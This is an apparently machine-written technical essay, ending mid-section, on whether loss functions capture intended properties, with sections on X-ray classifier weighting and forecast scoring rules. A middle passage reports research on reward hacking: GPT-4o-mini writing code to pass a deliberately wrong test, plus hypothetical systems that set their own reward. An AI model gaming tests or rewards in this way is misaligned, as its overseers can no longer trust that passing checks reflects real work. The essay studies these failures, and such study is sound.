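# Whether loss functions express the properties that matter for model outputs, and how to test them

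## What a loss function is and how one can be tested

A loss function is a rule that assigns a number to a model's output, with lower numbers for better outputs. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input (a photograph, today's weather, the opening words of a sentence) and returns an output (a label, a temperature map for tomorrow, a guess at the next word). Engineers use the loss during training, when a computer adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, and often use it again afterwards to choose the best of several models.

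The people who rely on the model usually care about a property they could describe without mentioning the loss, such as whether a diagnosis is correct, whether a forecast map looks like real weather, or whether events given a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. We call this the intended property. The loss may or may not change when this property does.

In symbols, write $x$ for an input, $y$ for the outcome that actually occurred, $f_\theta(x)$ for the output of a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the loss. The expected loss is the average of $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$ over all the cases the model might meet. Nobody can compute that average, so training works with a sample of $n$ cases:

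$$\hat L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Gradient descent is the usual way to lower the loss. The computer calculates how steeply the average loss changes as each parameter increases, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \hat L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. Large models go through many thousands of these steps. Because a model can do well on its training cases by memorising them, engineers set some cases aside as held-out data and measure the loss on those. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives a score called a reward, which is a loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

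### Choosing a loss chooses the answer

Suppose five buses arrive after 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 minutes, and a model must forecast the wait as a single number $a$. If the actual wait is $y$, three common losses are squared error, $(a-y)^2$; absolute error, $|a-y|$; and zero-one loss, which is 0 if the forecast is exactly right and 1 otherwise. Here are the average losses for three possible forecasts.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Zero-one loss |
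|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the mean) | **20.8** | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 (the median) | 24.8 | **2.8** | 0.8 |
| 1 (the most common value) | 29.8 | 3.0 | **0.6** |

Each loss has a different minimiser, the output that makes the expected loss as low as possible. The slope of the average squared error at $a$ is $2(a-4)$, which is zero only at the mean, 4. With absolute error, raising the forecast slightly increases the loss for every outcome below it and reduces the loss by the same amount for every outcome above it, so the best forecast is the median, which has as many outcomes below it as above. Average zero-one loss is the share of outcomes that differ from the forecast, so the most common value minimises it.

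None of the three answers is a mistake, but a traveller told "4 minutes" is given a wait that none of the five buses produced. Whoever picked squared error chose that answer, perhaps without noticing.

Gradient descent on squared loss finds the mean step by step. With a starting forecast of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the first slope is −8, so the forecast moves to 0.8, then to 1.44, and continues toward 4. The same procedure fails on zero-one loss because a tiny change in the forecast almost never changes the number of exact hits, so the slope is zero. Engineers who care about error rates therefore tend to train with a smoother loss and count the errors afterwards.

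Statisticians call a loss consistent for a quantity, such as the mean or the median, if stating that quantity honestly gives the lowest expected loss. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median (*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, 2021). *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) advises naming the loss before anyone forecasts, or else naming the quantity wanted. According to *Coherence and elicitability* (2013), in some realistic cases a skilful forecast ranks below an ignorant forecast of "no change" because the evaluator picked squared or absolute error without asking which quantity the forecaster meant to state.

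For some quantities, such as the variance (a measure of spread), no loss that compares a single stated number with a single outcome is consistent. An outcome that is certain to be 0 has variance 0, and so does an outcome that is certain to be 1. With a consistent loss, the answer "0" would have the lowest expected loss in both cases. It would then also have the lowest expected loss for a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, because the expected loss for the coin flip is the average of the other two. But the coin flip has variance 0.25, so the answer with the lowest expected loss would be wrong.

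### Losses for stated probabilities

Many models output a probability. For an event that either happens ($y=1$) or does not ($y=0$), the Brier score of a predicted probability $p$ is $(p-y)^2$. The logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the outcome that occurred.

If the true probability is $q$, the expected Brier score works out as

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

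which is lowest at $p=q$. The expected log loss, $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$, is also lowest there. Absolute error behaves differently. When $q$ is 0.7, a forecaster who honestly states 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while one who exaggerates to 1 has only 0.30.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the general definition of a proper scoring rule. Let $S(P,Q)$ be the expected score of a forecaster who states the distribution $P$ when the truth is $Q$. The scoring rule is proper if $S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q)$ for every $P$ and $Q$, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P=Q$. Brier and log loss are strictly proper, but absolute error applied to probabilities is not proper. The paper traces the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest.

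Language models use log loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are often parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its cross-entropy is the average log loss over the tokens that actually came next, and its perplexity is the exponential of that average. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to three successive tokens, the cross-entropy is 1.386 (in natural logarithms) and the perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 4 means the model's average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

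The same improvement can look larger when measured by perplexity than by cross-entropy. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, trained a small language model on medical questions and answers. Its held-out cross-entropy fell from 2.5314 to 2.1635, about 15%, while its perplexity fell from 12.57 to 8.70, or 31%. Tran and Dang add that neither figure is evidence that the model's medical answers are right.

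Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. If rain falls on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are of little use for planning because they are the same every day. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.21. Suppose half the days have no chance of rain and the other half have a 60% chance, and a second forecaster says 10% on the dry half and 90% on the other. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has a better (lower) Brier score of 0.17, because distinguishing the two kinds of day lowers the score more than the exaggeration raises it. The true probabilities would be calibrated and give the lowest score, but among imperfect forecasters a lower score does not always mean better calibration.

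### Training a model and judging one

Waghmare and Ziegel distinguish two uses of a scoring rule, and the distinction matters for losses in general. In training, the loss has to guide the model, so it needs usable gradients and must take little compute. Training with any strictly proper rule recovers the true distribution if data is unlimited, the model family includes that distribution and optimisation is perfect. With limited data, different rules favour different models.

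When a loss is used to judge finished models, it has to rank models that are all wrong to some degree, and strictly proper rules can disagree on that ranking even with unlimited data. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 10%, one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.100 and 0.113, where lower is better, so the forecaster who all but ruled out the flood ranks first. Their expected log losses are 0.69 and 0.40, which reverses the order. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that anyone comparing forecasts must choose the rule to suit the application, since the choice determines which kind of error counts for more.

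A loss can therefore do one job well and the other poorly, so evidence about one job is not enough to show how well it does the other.

### Five checks

Researchers use five kinds of check, under various names, to test whether a loss corresponds to an intended property.

The test that takes the least work is the *minimiser check*. You work out which output or model gives the lowest expected loss and judge whether that is what people wanted, as in the bus example. This needs a formula, an assumption about how outcomes vary and some algebra, and it can show that a loss is unsuitable before anyone spends money on training. Its weakness is that real models never reach the minimum, and two losses with the same minimiser can rank everything short of it differently, as the flood example shows.

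A *ranking check* orders a set of finished models by loss and again by the intended property, then compares the two lists. It requires a separate measure of the intended property, such as expert ratings, and enough models to make chance agreement unlikely. The lists may still agree because of a common cause, such as model size. Bigger models often have lower loss and also write better, but this alone doesn't show that lowering a given model's loss would improve its writing.

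In a *detection check*, the researcher spoils a correct forecast in a known way and counts how often the loss is worse for the spoiled version on a realistic amount of data. Statisticians call this rate the power of a test. A loss can pass the minimiser check and still do badly here, because the correct forecast's average advantage may be too small to show up in a few hundred cases. The results apply only to the kinds of error the researcher introduced.

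In the *learning check*, the experimenter trains one model with the loss and another with an alternative, keeps everything else the same, and judges both by the intended property. This provides the most direct evidence about how a loss works in training, but it requires at least two training runs, and more if the results vary from run to run. It provides little evidence about other data or much larger models, and a difference in the results does not by itself show which feature of the loss caused it.

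The last test is the *pressure check*, which involves optimising harder and harder against the loss and tracking whether the intended property keeps improving, levels off or gets worse. The optimiser must not have access to the measure of that property, or it will exploit the measure too. If the property is still improving when the experiment ends, we don't know what would happen with ten times the effort.

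### Whether the code computes the loss

Quite often, the loss that a training run reports is not the loss that somebody specified, though all of the above assumes that it is. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system in use at Amazon that compares each part of a language-model training run with a trusted reference. It found 61 problems across three software frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that the run continued with no error message.

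One of the silent faults was in the loss itself. When engineers train a chat model on example conversations, they use a mask to mark which tokens count toward the loss, normally those the model would have to write. For a model called GLM-5.3-Flash, the mask left out the token that ends a reply, so the computed loss omitted that token even though the written loss included it. The loss fell as usual because the rest of each conversation still counted, but nothing in the training taught the model to stop. In terms of the minimiser check, a model could reach the lowest possible computed loss while giving that token any probability.

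In another case, a loading error scrambled part of a model's weights. Training began at a loss of 17.08, instead of the 1.48 expected from a correctly loaded model, and the loss then fell. The run passed the checks on whole training runs because they tested whether training was stable, not whether the loss was at the right level. Comparing the starting loss with its expected value would have shown that something was wrong, but no one had done this.

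Tran and Dang ran the same training recipe on two independently written software systems and found 17 faults by comparing the results. The most damaging was in how the software formatted each conversation before passing it to the model. Fixing that changed the held-out loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much as fixing two arithmetic errors. Their quickest precaution, which takes minutes, is to compare the untrained model's loss on both systems. Their two losses agreed to six decimal places, at 3.672389.

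### Can a loss capture what people want?

The five checks compare the loss with the intended property, as two separate things. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether it makes sense to go further and say that a loss *captures* what people want.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, gave the best-known definition on the affirmative side in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). An objective is "outer aligned" if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, has aims that people would not judge harmful if the model pursued them without mistakes. Maximising the number of paperclips fails this definition, however much data there is. Hubinger uses "inner alignment" for the separate problem that a trained model may have a different objective from the one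 its designers used to train it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger explained how this could happen. A model that searches through possible plans must select among them by some criterion, which acts as an objective, and designers need that objective to be one they like.

The word "every" makes the definition very hard to satisfy. For any model with the lowest possible loss, one can imagine another that gives identical outputs but does something harmful while computing them. A loss computed from outputs alone cannot distinguish the two, so no such loss would qualify. In *Is "outer alignment" meant to be applicable in the general case?*, Hubinger accepted that a loss is aligned only relative to some class of models, and that the class the definition used, all functions, is too large. Using a smaller class seems right, but then nobody can certify a loss without saying something about which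 models training is likely to produce.

Alex Turner, who publishes as TurnTrout, rejects the question of whether loss functions express the properties that matter. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that a reward or loss is a signal that changes a model. When a robot receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot need not come to care about the reward, and the reward function does not describe what the robot values or what its makers want. Turner therefore advises researchers to stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximise and to study how training builds good or bad habits of thought. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023) summarises a later essay in which Turner criticises a three-step plan: write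 what people want into a loss, train on it, and get the AI to care only about that loss. Turner claims that every step adds a needless difficulty or assumption.

Two examples from an online exchange with Turner make the disagreement easier to see. A defender of the idea that a loss can capture what people want proposed tic-tac-toe: the reward is +1 when X has won, −1 when O has won and 0 on every other turn, and what the designer wants is for X to win in as few turns as possible. Turner accepted that this works for an abstract game. In the physical world, though, a system could score perfectly by setting its own reward to +1, or by feeding itself images of a won board, without playing in any ordinary sense. By the "every optimal model" standard, then, even tic-tac-toe is an unsolved alignment problem, and since training on that signal does in practice produce a program that plays tic-tac-toe,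 Turner takes this as a mark against the standard. (The example also has a plainer flaw. A slow win earns the same +1 as a quick one, so unless the training procedure discounts later rewards, the reward leaves out part of what the designer asked for. A minimiser check catches this at once.)

The other example was a digit classifier. A hypothetical function gives every possible 96-by-96-pixel greyscale image the right label, 0 to 9, or X if the image shows no clear digit. Nobody can write this function down, but the defender said that it captures what one wants from the classifier, and that a set of correctly labelled images does so imperfectly. Turner agreed that the function would supply the right corrections during training and that anyone could use it directly as a classifier, but denied that it represents the designer's goal. Many different networks can fit the same labels, and not all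 of them would be safe.

The two views imply different tests. On Hubinger's view, a loss can be examined on paper by asking what is optimal for it, and the trained model then needs a separate examination. On Turner's view, knowing what is optimal reveals little about the model that training will produce, so testing has to rely mostly on the learning check, which should examine how the model reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves.

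In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one wrong test, and told it to pass the tests at any cost. The model cheated 28% of the time by writing code to fit the wrong test. The researchers threw out every cheating solution, kept 146 honest ones together with the model's written reasoning, and trained the same model on them with the instruction removed. On new problems from the same source, the model cheated more often than before the training. Half of the reasoning passages in the training data mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them.

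A perfect imitator of that training data would never cheat on such problems, so a minimiser check would have found nothing wrong. Only training the model and looking at the result exposed the fault. This supports Turner's view, as Turner, who had suggested the idea, pointed out. The support is modest, because the data set was small, the task was narrow, and the same data made GPT-4.1, which had often cheated before, cheat less. Several readers asked for a run on the answers alone, without the reasoning, to see whether the effect would disappear.

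Both positions have since changed. Turner still holds that reward functions do not represent goals in realistic settings, but has withdrawn one argument against the idea that models will come to seek reward for its own sake. The argument was that a model early in training would not know what reward is. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it. If a model did come to pursue its reward directly, Hubinger's question about what is optimal for that reward would matter a great deal.

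In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger now describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, where people cannot reliably tell whether an output was good. Hubinger thought in late 2025 that models had not reached that point, since people could still review their actions directly. Past that point, the ranking, learning and pressure checks would all become unreliable, because each requires someone to measure the intended property without using the loss.

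## Chest X-rays: a loss that weights errors by their human cost

Detecting pneumonia on a chest X-ray is a much easier problem than overseeing a system smarter than its overseers, because doctors can usually find out who was ill and people can put a number on how bad each kind of error is. The training loss can then weight errors by those numbers, so that if missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it counts 99 times as heavily. In November 2025 four economists reported that this weighting made their models worse, even when they judged the models by the weighted loss itself. To explain this result, we first need to explain why classifiers don't train on the number of errors they make.

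### Why classifiers train on a substitute

A classifier that sorts X-rays into two classes usually computes a score $f(x)$, which is positive for "pneumonia" and negative for "no pneumonia". If $y$ is +1 for patients who have pneumonia and −1 for those who don't, the classifier is right whenever the margin $m = yf(x)$ is positive. Zero-one loss counts the cases the classifier gets wrong. Gradient descent cannot lower this count, as the bus example showed. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) point out in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* that even finding the straight-line rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

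Engineers therefore use a surrogate loss, a function of the margin that is easier to minimise. The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, is the cross-entropy of a classifier that turns its score into a probability. Another common choice is the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$. Both are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it, so training a simple model can't get stuck in a false minimum.

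Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when a surrogate leads to the right decisions. If some patients in a group with identical-looking X-rays have pneumonia, putting the whole group in whichever class is more common makes the fewest errors. A surrogate is "classification-calibrated" if the score with the lowest expected loss always has the sign of the more common class. (This is unrelated to whether stated probabilities are calibrated.) A convex surrogate is classification-calibrated exactly when its curve has no kink at a margin of zero and slopes downward there.

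Their example of a failure is a loss that looks harmless because it always falls as the margin grows. It equals $e^{-2m}$ when the margin is zero or negative and $e^{-m}$ when it is positive, so it has a kink at zero. If 40% of a group have pneumonia, the score with the lowest expected loss is exactly 0, which favours neither class. The same is true for any share between a third and two thirds.

If a surrogate passes the test, minimizing its expected loss also minimizes the error rate. Statisticians call such a surrogate consistent with zero-one loss. Logistic loss is consistent, but the guarantee is loose when training stops short of the minimum. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, proved that the excess error rate is at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the excess cross-entropy. A classifier whose cross-entropy is within 0.02 of the best possible could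 still have an error rate up to 20 percentage points above the minimum. To guarantee a gap of no more than 2 points, the cross-entropy would have to be within 0.0002. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, found this square-root relationship across the usual smooth surrogates. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) proposes smooth losses for which the relationship is linear.

### When the model is limited

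Bartlett and colleagues assumed that the model could represent any function. Real models can't, and Ben-David and colleagues give a simple example of what can go wrong as a result. The version here fills in specific numbers. Each of 100 patients has a single measurement $x$. Forty-five are ill and have $x=0.01$, and 45 are healthy and have $x=-0.01$. The other ten are outliers, with five ill patients at $x=-1$ and five healthy ones at $x=1$. The classifier has to use a score of the form $wx+b$.

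The best rule of this kind predicts illness when $x$ is positive, and it makes 10 errors. But the outliers are a hundred times further from zero than everyone else, so a positive $w$ gives them large scores with the wrong sign, which cross-entropy penalises heavily. Cross-entropy is lowest at $w\approx-3$, where the model classifies the ten outliers correctly and the other 90 patients incorrectly. A more flexible model could classify all 100 correctly, and minimising cross-entropy would lead it to do so.

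Mao and colleagues allow for limited models by comparing a classifier $h$ with the best one in its own class of models, $\mathcal H$. Write $R$ for expected loss and $R^*$ for the lowest expected loss in the class. The bound for cross-entropy becomes

$$R_{01}(h)-R_{01}^*(\mathcal H)\;\le\;\sqrt{2\big(R_{\log}(h)-R_{\log}^*(\mathcal H)+M_{\log}(\mathcal H)\big)}-M_{01}(\mathcal H).$$

The new term $M$, the minimisability gap, is the difference between the lowest average loss a single model in the class can reach and the average you would get if you could pick a different model for every input. In the example, the best single straight-line score has a cross-entropy of 0.64, while picking a separate one for each patient would bring it to essentially zero. With a gap of 0.64, the right-hand side is above 1, so the bound excludes nothing. The gap is presumably much smaller for a large neural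 network, though it is hard to calculate.

Consistency for unlimited models can be the wrong goal. Zhong describes experiments by Long and Servedio in which losses consistent only for the class of models in use did significantly better than a loss consistent for unlimited models.

### Two ways to use a 99-to-1 cost

If the probability of pneumonia is $p$, calling the X-ray clear has an expected loss of $99p$ and raising the alarm has an expected loss of $1-p$. Raising the alarm has the lower expected loss when $p$ is above 1 in 100.

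One way to build this into a classifier is to multiply the loss on every pneumonia image by 99. If the model outputs $r$, its expected loss is then

$$-99p\log r-(1-p)\log(1-r).$$

This is ordinary cross-entropy with $99p$ and $1-p$ in place of the two probabilities, so it is lowest when $r$ divides the total in the same proportion:

$$r=\frac{99p}{99p+1-p}.$$

The output exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p$ exceeds 0.01, so raising the alarm above 0.5 gives the right decisions. Alternatively, one can train the model on ordinary cross-entropy and apply the formula for $r$ afterwards. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so it is lowest when the model outputs $p$.

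Both approaches pass a minimiser check. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014) extends the theory of consistency to errors with unequal weights, including the case where a false alarm has weight $c$ and a miss has weight $1-c$. Here $c=0.01$, and weighted cross-entropy is consistent with that weighted error. *Balancing the Scales* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proved that such weighted losses are not consistent with the plain error count. This is expected, because a rule that raises the alarm at 1% is designed to allow many false alarms.

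Many engineers would still expect weighted training to do better, because it lets the network concentrate on the cases that matter while it is learning. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the aligned learning premise and tests it with a learning check.

The researchers used a public collection of 112,120 X-ray images with computer-assigned labels, and kept the 91,324 that had a single label, including "no finding". They trained a standard 121-layer network for 40 passes through the training data. They emphasised four conditions in turn, giving each a weight 99 times that of every other class, and in another experiment they weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency. For everyday photographs, they used two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. They emphasised the hardest class in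 each collection, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

They trained every model five times with the weighted loss and five times with the ordinary loss, then used the formula to adjust the outputs of the models trained with the ordinary loss. They scaled the weights so that a model that outputs only the base rates would have the same expected loss under both, which rules out a simple difference in the overall size of the training steps. They then scored both sets of models on test images by the weighted loss and by a "classification utility" that adds up the weights of the images each model classified correctly. The table gives averages over the five runs, each taken at its best point in training.

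| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (substance in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
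| X-ray classes by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower weighted loss in all seven cases. In every case except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs was better than the best of the five weighted runs. For pneumonia, the adjusted models did better at every epoch.

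The gains in utility are much less impressive, and utility is closer than loss to what a hospital would care about. Two of the seven averages did not change. The 27% reduction in loss for cats came with a utility gain of only 0.1%, because the model already classified nearly every image correctly. Pneumonia had the largest gain, 5.8%, but only about 0.3% of the training images show pneumonia. At that rate there would be roughly 270 cases in the whole collection and 55 in the test set, so a few patients could change the result noticeably. Averaging over five training runs reduces the random variation from training, but not the uncertainty from having so few patients with pneumonia.

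Dropping the weights without accounting for the cost ratio in some other way would also be a mistake. For pneumonia, the team scored the ordinary models with no adjustment, and these did significantly worse than the weighted ones.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two jobs that a classifier does, which are learning how likely pneumonia is given the image and choosing an output based on that probability. They describe the loss as providing an incentive for each job. In practice, the incentive is the slope of the loss that gradient descent follows.

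The weighted loss gets choosing right, as the formula for $r$ shows. The trouble is with learning. Here is the best output for several probabilities of pneumonia:

| Probability of pneumonia, $p$ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best output under 99-to-1 weights, $r$ | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

If a patient's estimated chance of pneumonia rises from 10% to 50%, the output that minimizes the weighted loss only rises from 0.92 to 0.99. This change hardly lowers the loss, so gradient descent gives the network little push to learn the image features that distinguish the two estimates. In the extreme case, where the pneumonia class has all the weight, the best output is 1 for every image, and using the image cannot lower the loss.

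To calculate how much smaller the push is, suppose 30% of a group of patients have pneumonia, and the network learns to split the group into two equal halves with rates of 10% and 50%. Ordinary cross-entropy falls by 0.102 per patient. The weighted loss, with weights of 1.98 and 0.02 so that they average 1 as before, falls by only 0.008. Making both weights larger would not help, because engineers would have to reduce the step size to compensate.

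However, someone with these costs doesn't need to tell 10% from 50%, since both are far above the 1% threshold for raising an alarm. The distinctions that change decisions are those around 1%. If the network splits a group with a 1% rate into halves with rates of 0.1% and 1.9%, ordinary cross-entropy falls by 0.0050 and the weighted loss by 0.0057. So weighting slightly *increases* the reward for learning distinctions at the threshold. Autor and colleagues note that the incentive is stronger at extreme probabilities, and accept that weighted training might work best where the early learning is very easy.

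This makes their explanation less complete than it seems. With pneumonia in only 0.3% of images, a large share of patients must have probabilities in the low range, where weighting doesn't weaken the incentive. Perhaps the features that separate 10% from 50% also help to separate 0.1% from 1.9%, so a loss that strongly rewards learning the first distinction also improves the network at the second. This seems plausible to us, but the experiments don't test it.

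The mathematics doesn't settle the question either. The paper's main theorem shows that, for a strictly proper loss and any sensible set of utilities, the output with the lowest weighted loss gives each class its expected utility divided by the total. That theorem is about choosing an output, while a second result gives the slope of the loss with respect to what the model has learned. Neither proves that the model will learn more in ordinary training. And if a model could learn all there is to learn from the images, the adjustment afterwards would be enough.

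### Other explanations

A simpler explanation is that weighting reduces the effective amount of training data. When 0.3% of the images each count 99 times as much as each of the others, a few hundred images strongly influence training, and the network can memorise their accidental features. By a standard rule of thumb for weighted samples, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the roughly 64,000 training X-rays carry about as much information as 3,500 equally weighted ones. Cortes and colleagues also warn that weighting risks overfitting the rare classes.

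Autor and colleagues consider a related idea, the Gauss–Markov theorem, under which unweighted estimates are best if the noise is the same everywhere. They reject it because it would predict that ordinary training wins even without the adjustment, but ordinary training doesn't win in that case. We don't find this convincing, because the unadjusted model outputs $p$ while $r$ minimizes the weighted loss, so that model would do badly on the weighted loss however well it had learned. The comparison shows that the adjustment is necessary, but it doesn't show whether weighted training does worse because of a weak incentive or because of wasted data.

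A third possibility is that the weighted networks learned just as much but their outputs were poorly calibrated. The test scores the raw outputs, so if they were overconfident, the weighted loss would be high even if the networks ranked patients well. Recalibrating both sets of models on held-out images before scoring them would show how much of the gap is due to learning. The paper explains how such a recalibration could work but doesn't report this comparison.

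It may not matter much to someone building a classifier which of these is right, since they all support the same procedure, but it matters more for predicting where the result will hold.

### Where weighting may still help

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, studied a closely related choice in business decisions such as how much stock to order. One method fits a probability model by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising log loss, and then picks the cheapest action. The other picks the model whose recommended actions would have cost least on past data. With plenty of data and a family of models that includes the truth, the first method is better, and not only on average, because its chance of exceeding any given amount of avoidable cost is no higher than the second's.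 When the family does not include the truth, the second method is better.

The result reverses because a limited model must make some errors, and weighting the loss by harm shifts those errors to cases where they do less harm. The straight-line classifier with ten outliers could not fit every patient either, and training it with ordinary cross-entropy produced errors on patients for whom they were more harmful. By this reasoning, weighted training is more likely to help when a small model, such as a short checklist or a linear score, is used on a complicated problem. The theorems cover smooth statistical models with very large samples, so they apply to image networks only by analogy. Autor and colleagues used large networks and did not vary their size, so repeating the experiment with much smaller ones would be useful.

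Their result also seems to depend on the number of classes. In earlier two-class work on pneumonia alone, three of the same researchers found an effect in the same direction but too small to matter much in practice. They suggest the harm grows with the complexity of the problem. They also cite a 2022 comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues, which concluded that including costs in the final decision matters more than whether they enter during training or afterwards. Cortes and colleagues describe weighting as popular and often effective, but say its results depend on the data, the model and the measure of success, and often on a lot of tuning.

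Stopping time could matter too, because large networks can train until the weights have almost no effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers with widely different class weights. Early on, the weights shifted the networks' decisions in the expected direction. After many epochs, the weights had no clear relationship to the share of images the networks put in each class. Removing some of the training images from one class did have a noticeable effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that the effect of the weights also faded for cats and dogs over 500 epochs.

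*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical account of why the effect of the weights fades when a network is large enough to separate the training classes perfectly. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, it can push the loss toward zero just by making all its scores larger, whatever the weights are. However, Byrd and Lipton still saw some effect from the weights in one type of network after 1,000 epochs.

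Fading probably doesn't explain the X-ray result. Both methods reached their best scores within the first ten epochs, when the loss weights should have had the most influence. The adjusted models were ahead for pneumonia in all 40 epochs, so stopping at a different one would have led to the same conclusion. Much longer training could change the size of the gap, but probably not in favour of weighting, because once the loss weights had no effect, the network would need the adjustment after training anyway.

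Adjusting afterwards depends on the model's probabilities being right, especially the very small ones. If the threshold is 1% and the network predicts 0.5% for patients whose true risk is 2%, ill patients will be sent home. Anyone using this method should therefore check calibration in that range, although there are few cases to check it with. The advantage is that the cost ratio isn't built into the network, as it is when training with 99-to-1 weights. A hospital that thinks a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm can raise the threshold from 1 in 100 to 1 in 21 and keep the same model.

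## Probability forecasts: scoring rules tested on known errors

Checking a model's probabilities is hard when few patients are ill, even though each X-ray has only one yes-or-no answer. Other forecasts cover thousands of quantities at once, such as the output of every solar plant in a region for each ten-minute period of the day. Strictly proper scoring rules exist for these forecasts too, and they pass the minimiser check by definition. But forecasters average the score over a few dozen outcomes at most, so a faulty forecast may score as well as a correct one.

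### Scores for a whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is for forecasts of a single number. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $x$, and $y$ is the actual outcome, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent random draws from the forecast. The integral is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most $x$", added up over every $x$. In the version on the right, the first term is the average distance from the forecast's draws to the outcome. The second term subtracts half the average distance between two draws, so forecasters gain nothing by understating their uncertainty. When the forecast is a single number, CRPS equals the absolute error. Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as the most popular rule for numerical outcomes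 in meteorology, and engineers now also train weather models with it.

For a forecast of $d$ quantities, people often average the $d$ separate CRPS values. The energy score instead uses the straight-line distance between whole lists of $d$ numbers:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\beta(F,y)=\mathbb E\|X-y\|^\beta-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\|X-X'\|^\beta .$$

It is strictly proper for any $\beta$ between 0 and 2, and with $\beta=1$ and one quantity it is the CRPS. The variogram score compares differences between pairs of quantities:

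$$\mathrm{VS}_p(F,y)=\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\Big(\mathbb E|X_i-X_j|^p-|y_i-y_j|^p\Big)^2 .$$

For each pair of quantities, the variogram score takes the absolute difference raised to a power $p$, often 0.5, and measures how far the forecast's expected value was from the observed one. The weights $w_{ij}$ let the user emphasise some pairs. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because adding the same amount to every forecast quantity leaves all the differences unchanged.

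### Two solar plants

Suppose each of two solar plants produces either 10 units of electricity in an hour or none, with equal probability. They stand side by side under the same clouds, so they always rise and fall together. One forecaster knows this, while another gives the same 50% chance for each plant but treats the plants as independent. Their expected scores are:

| Score (lower is better) | Forecast with linked plants (true) | Forecast with independent plants |
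|---|---|---|
| CRPS averaged over the plants | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Energy score, $\beta=1$ | 3.54 | 4.27 |
| Variogram score, $p=0.5$, equal weights | 0 | 5 |

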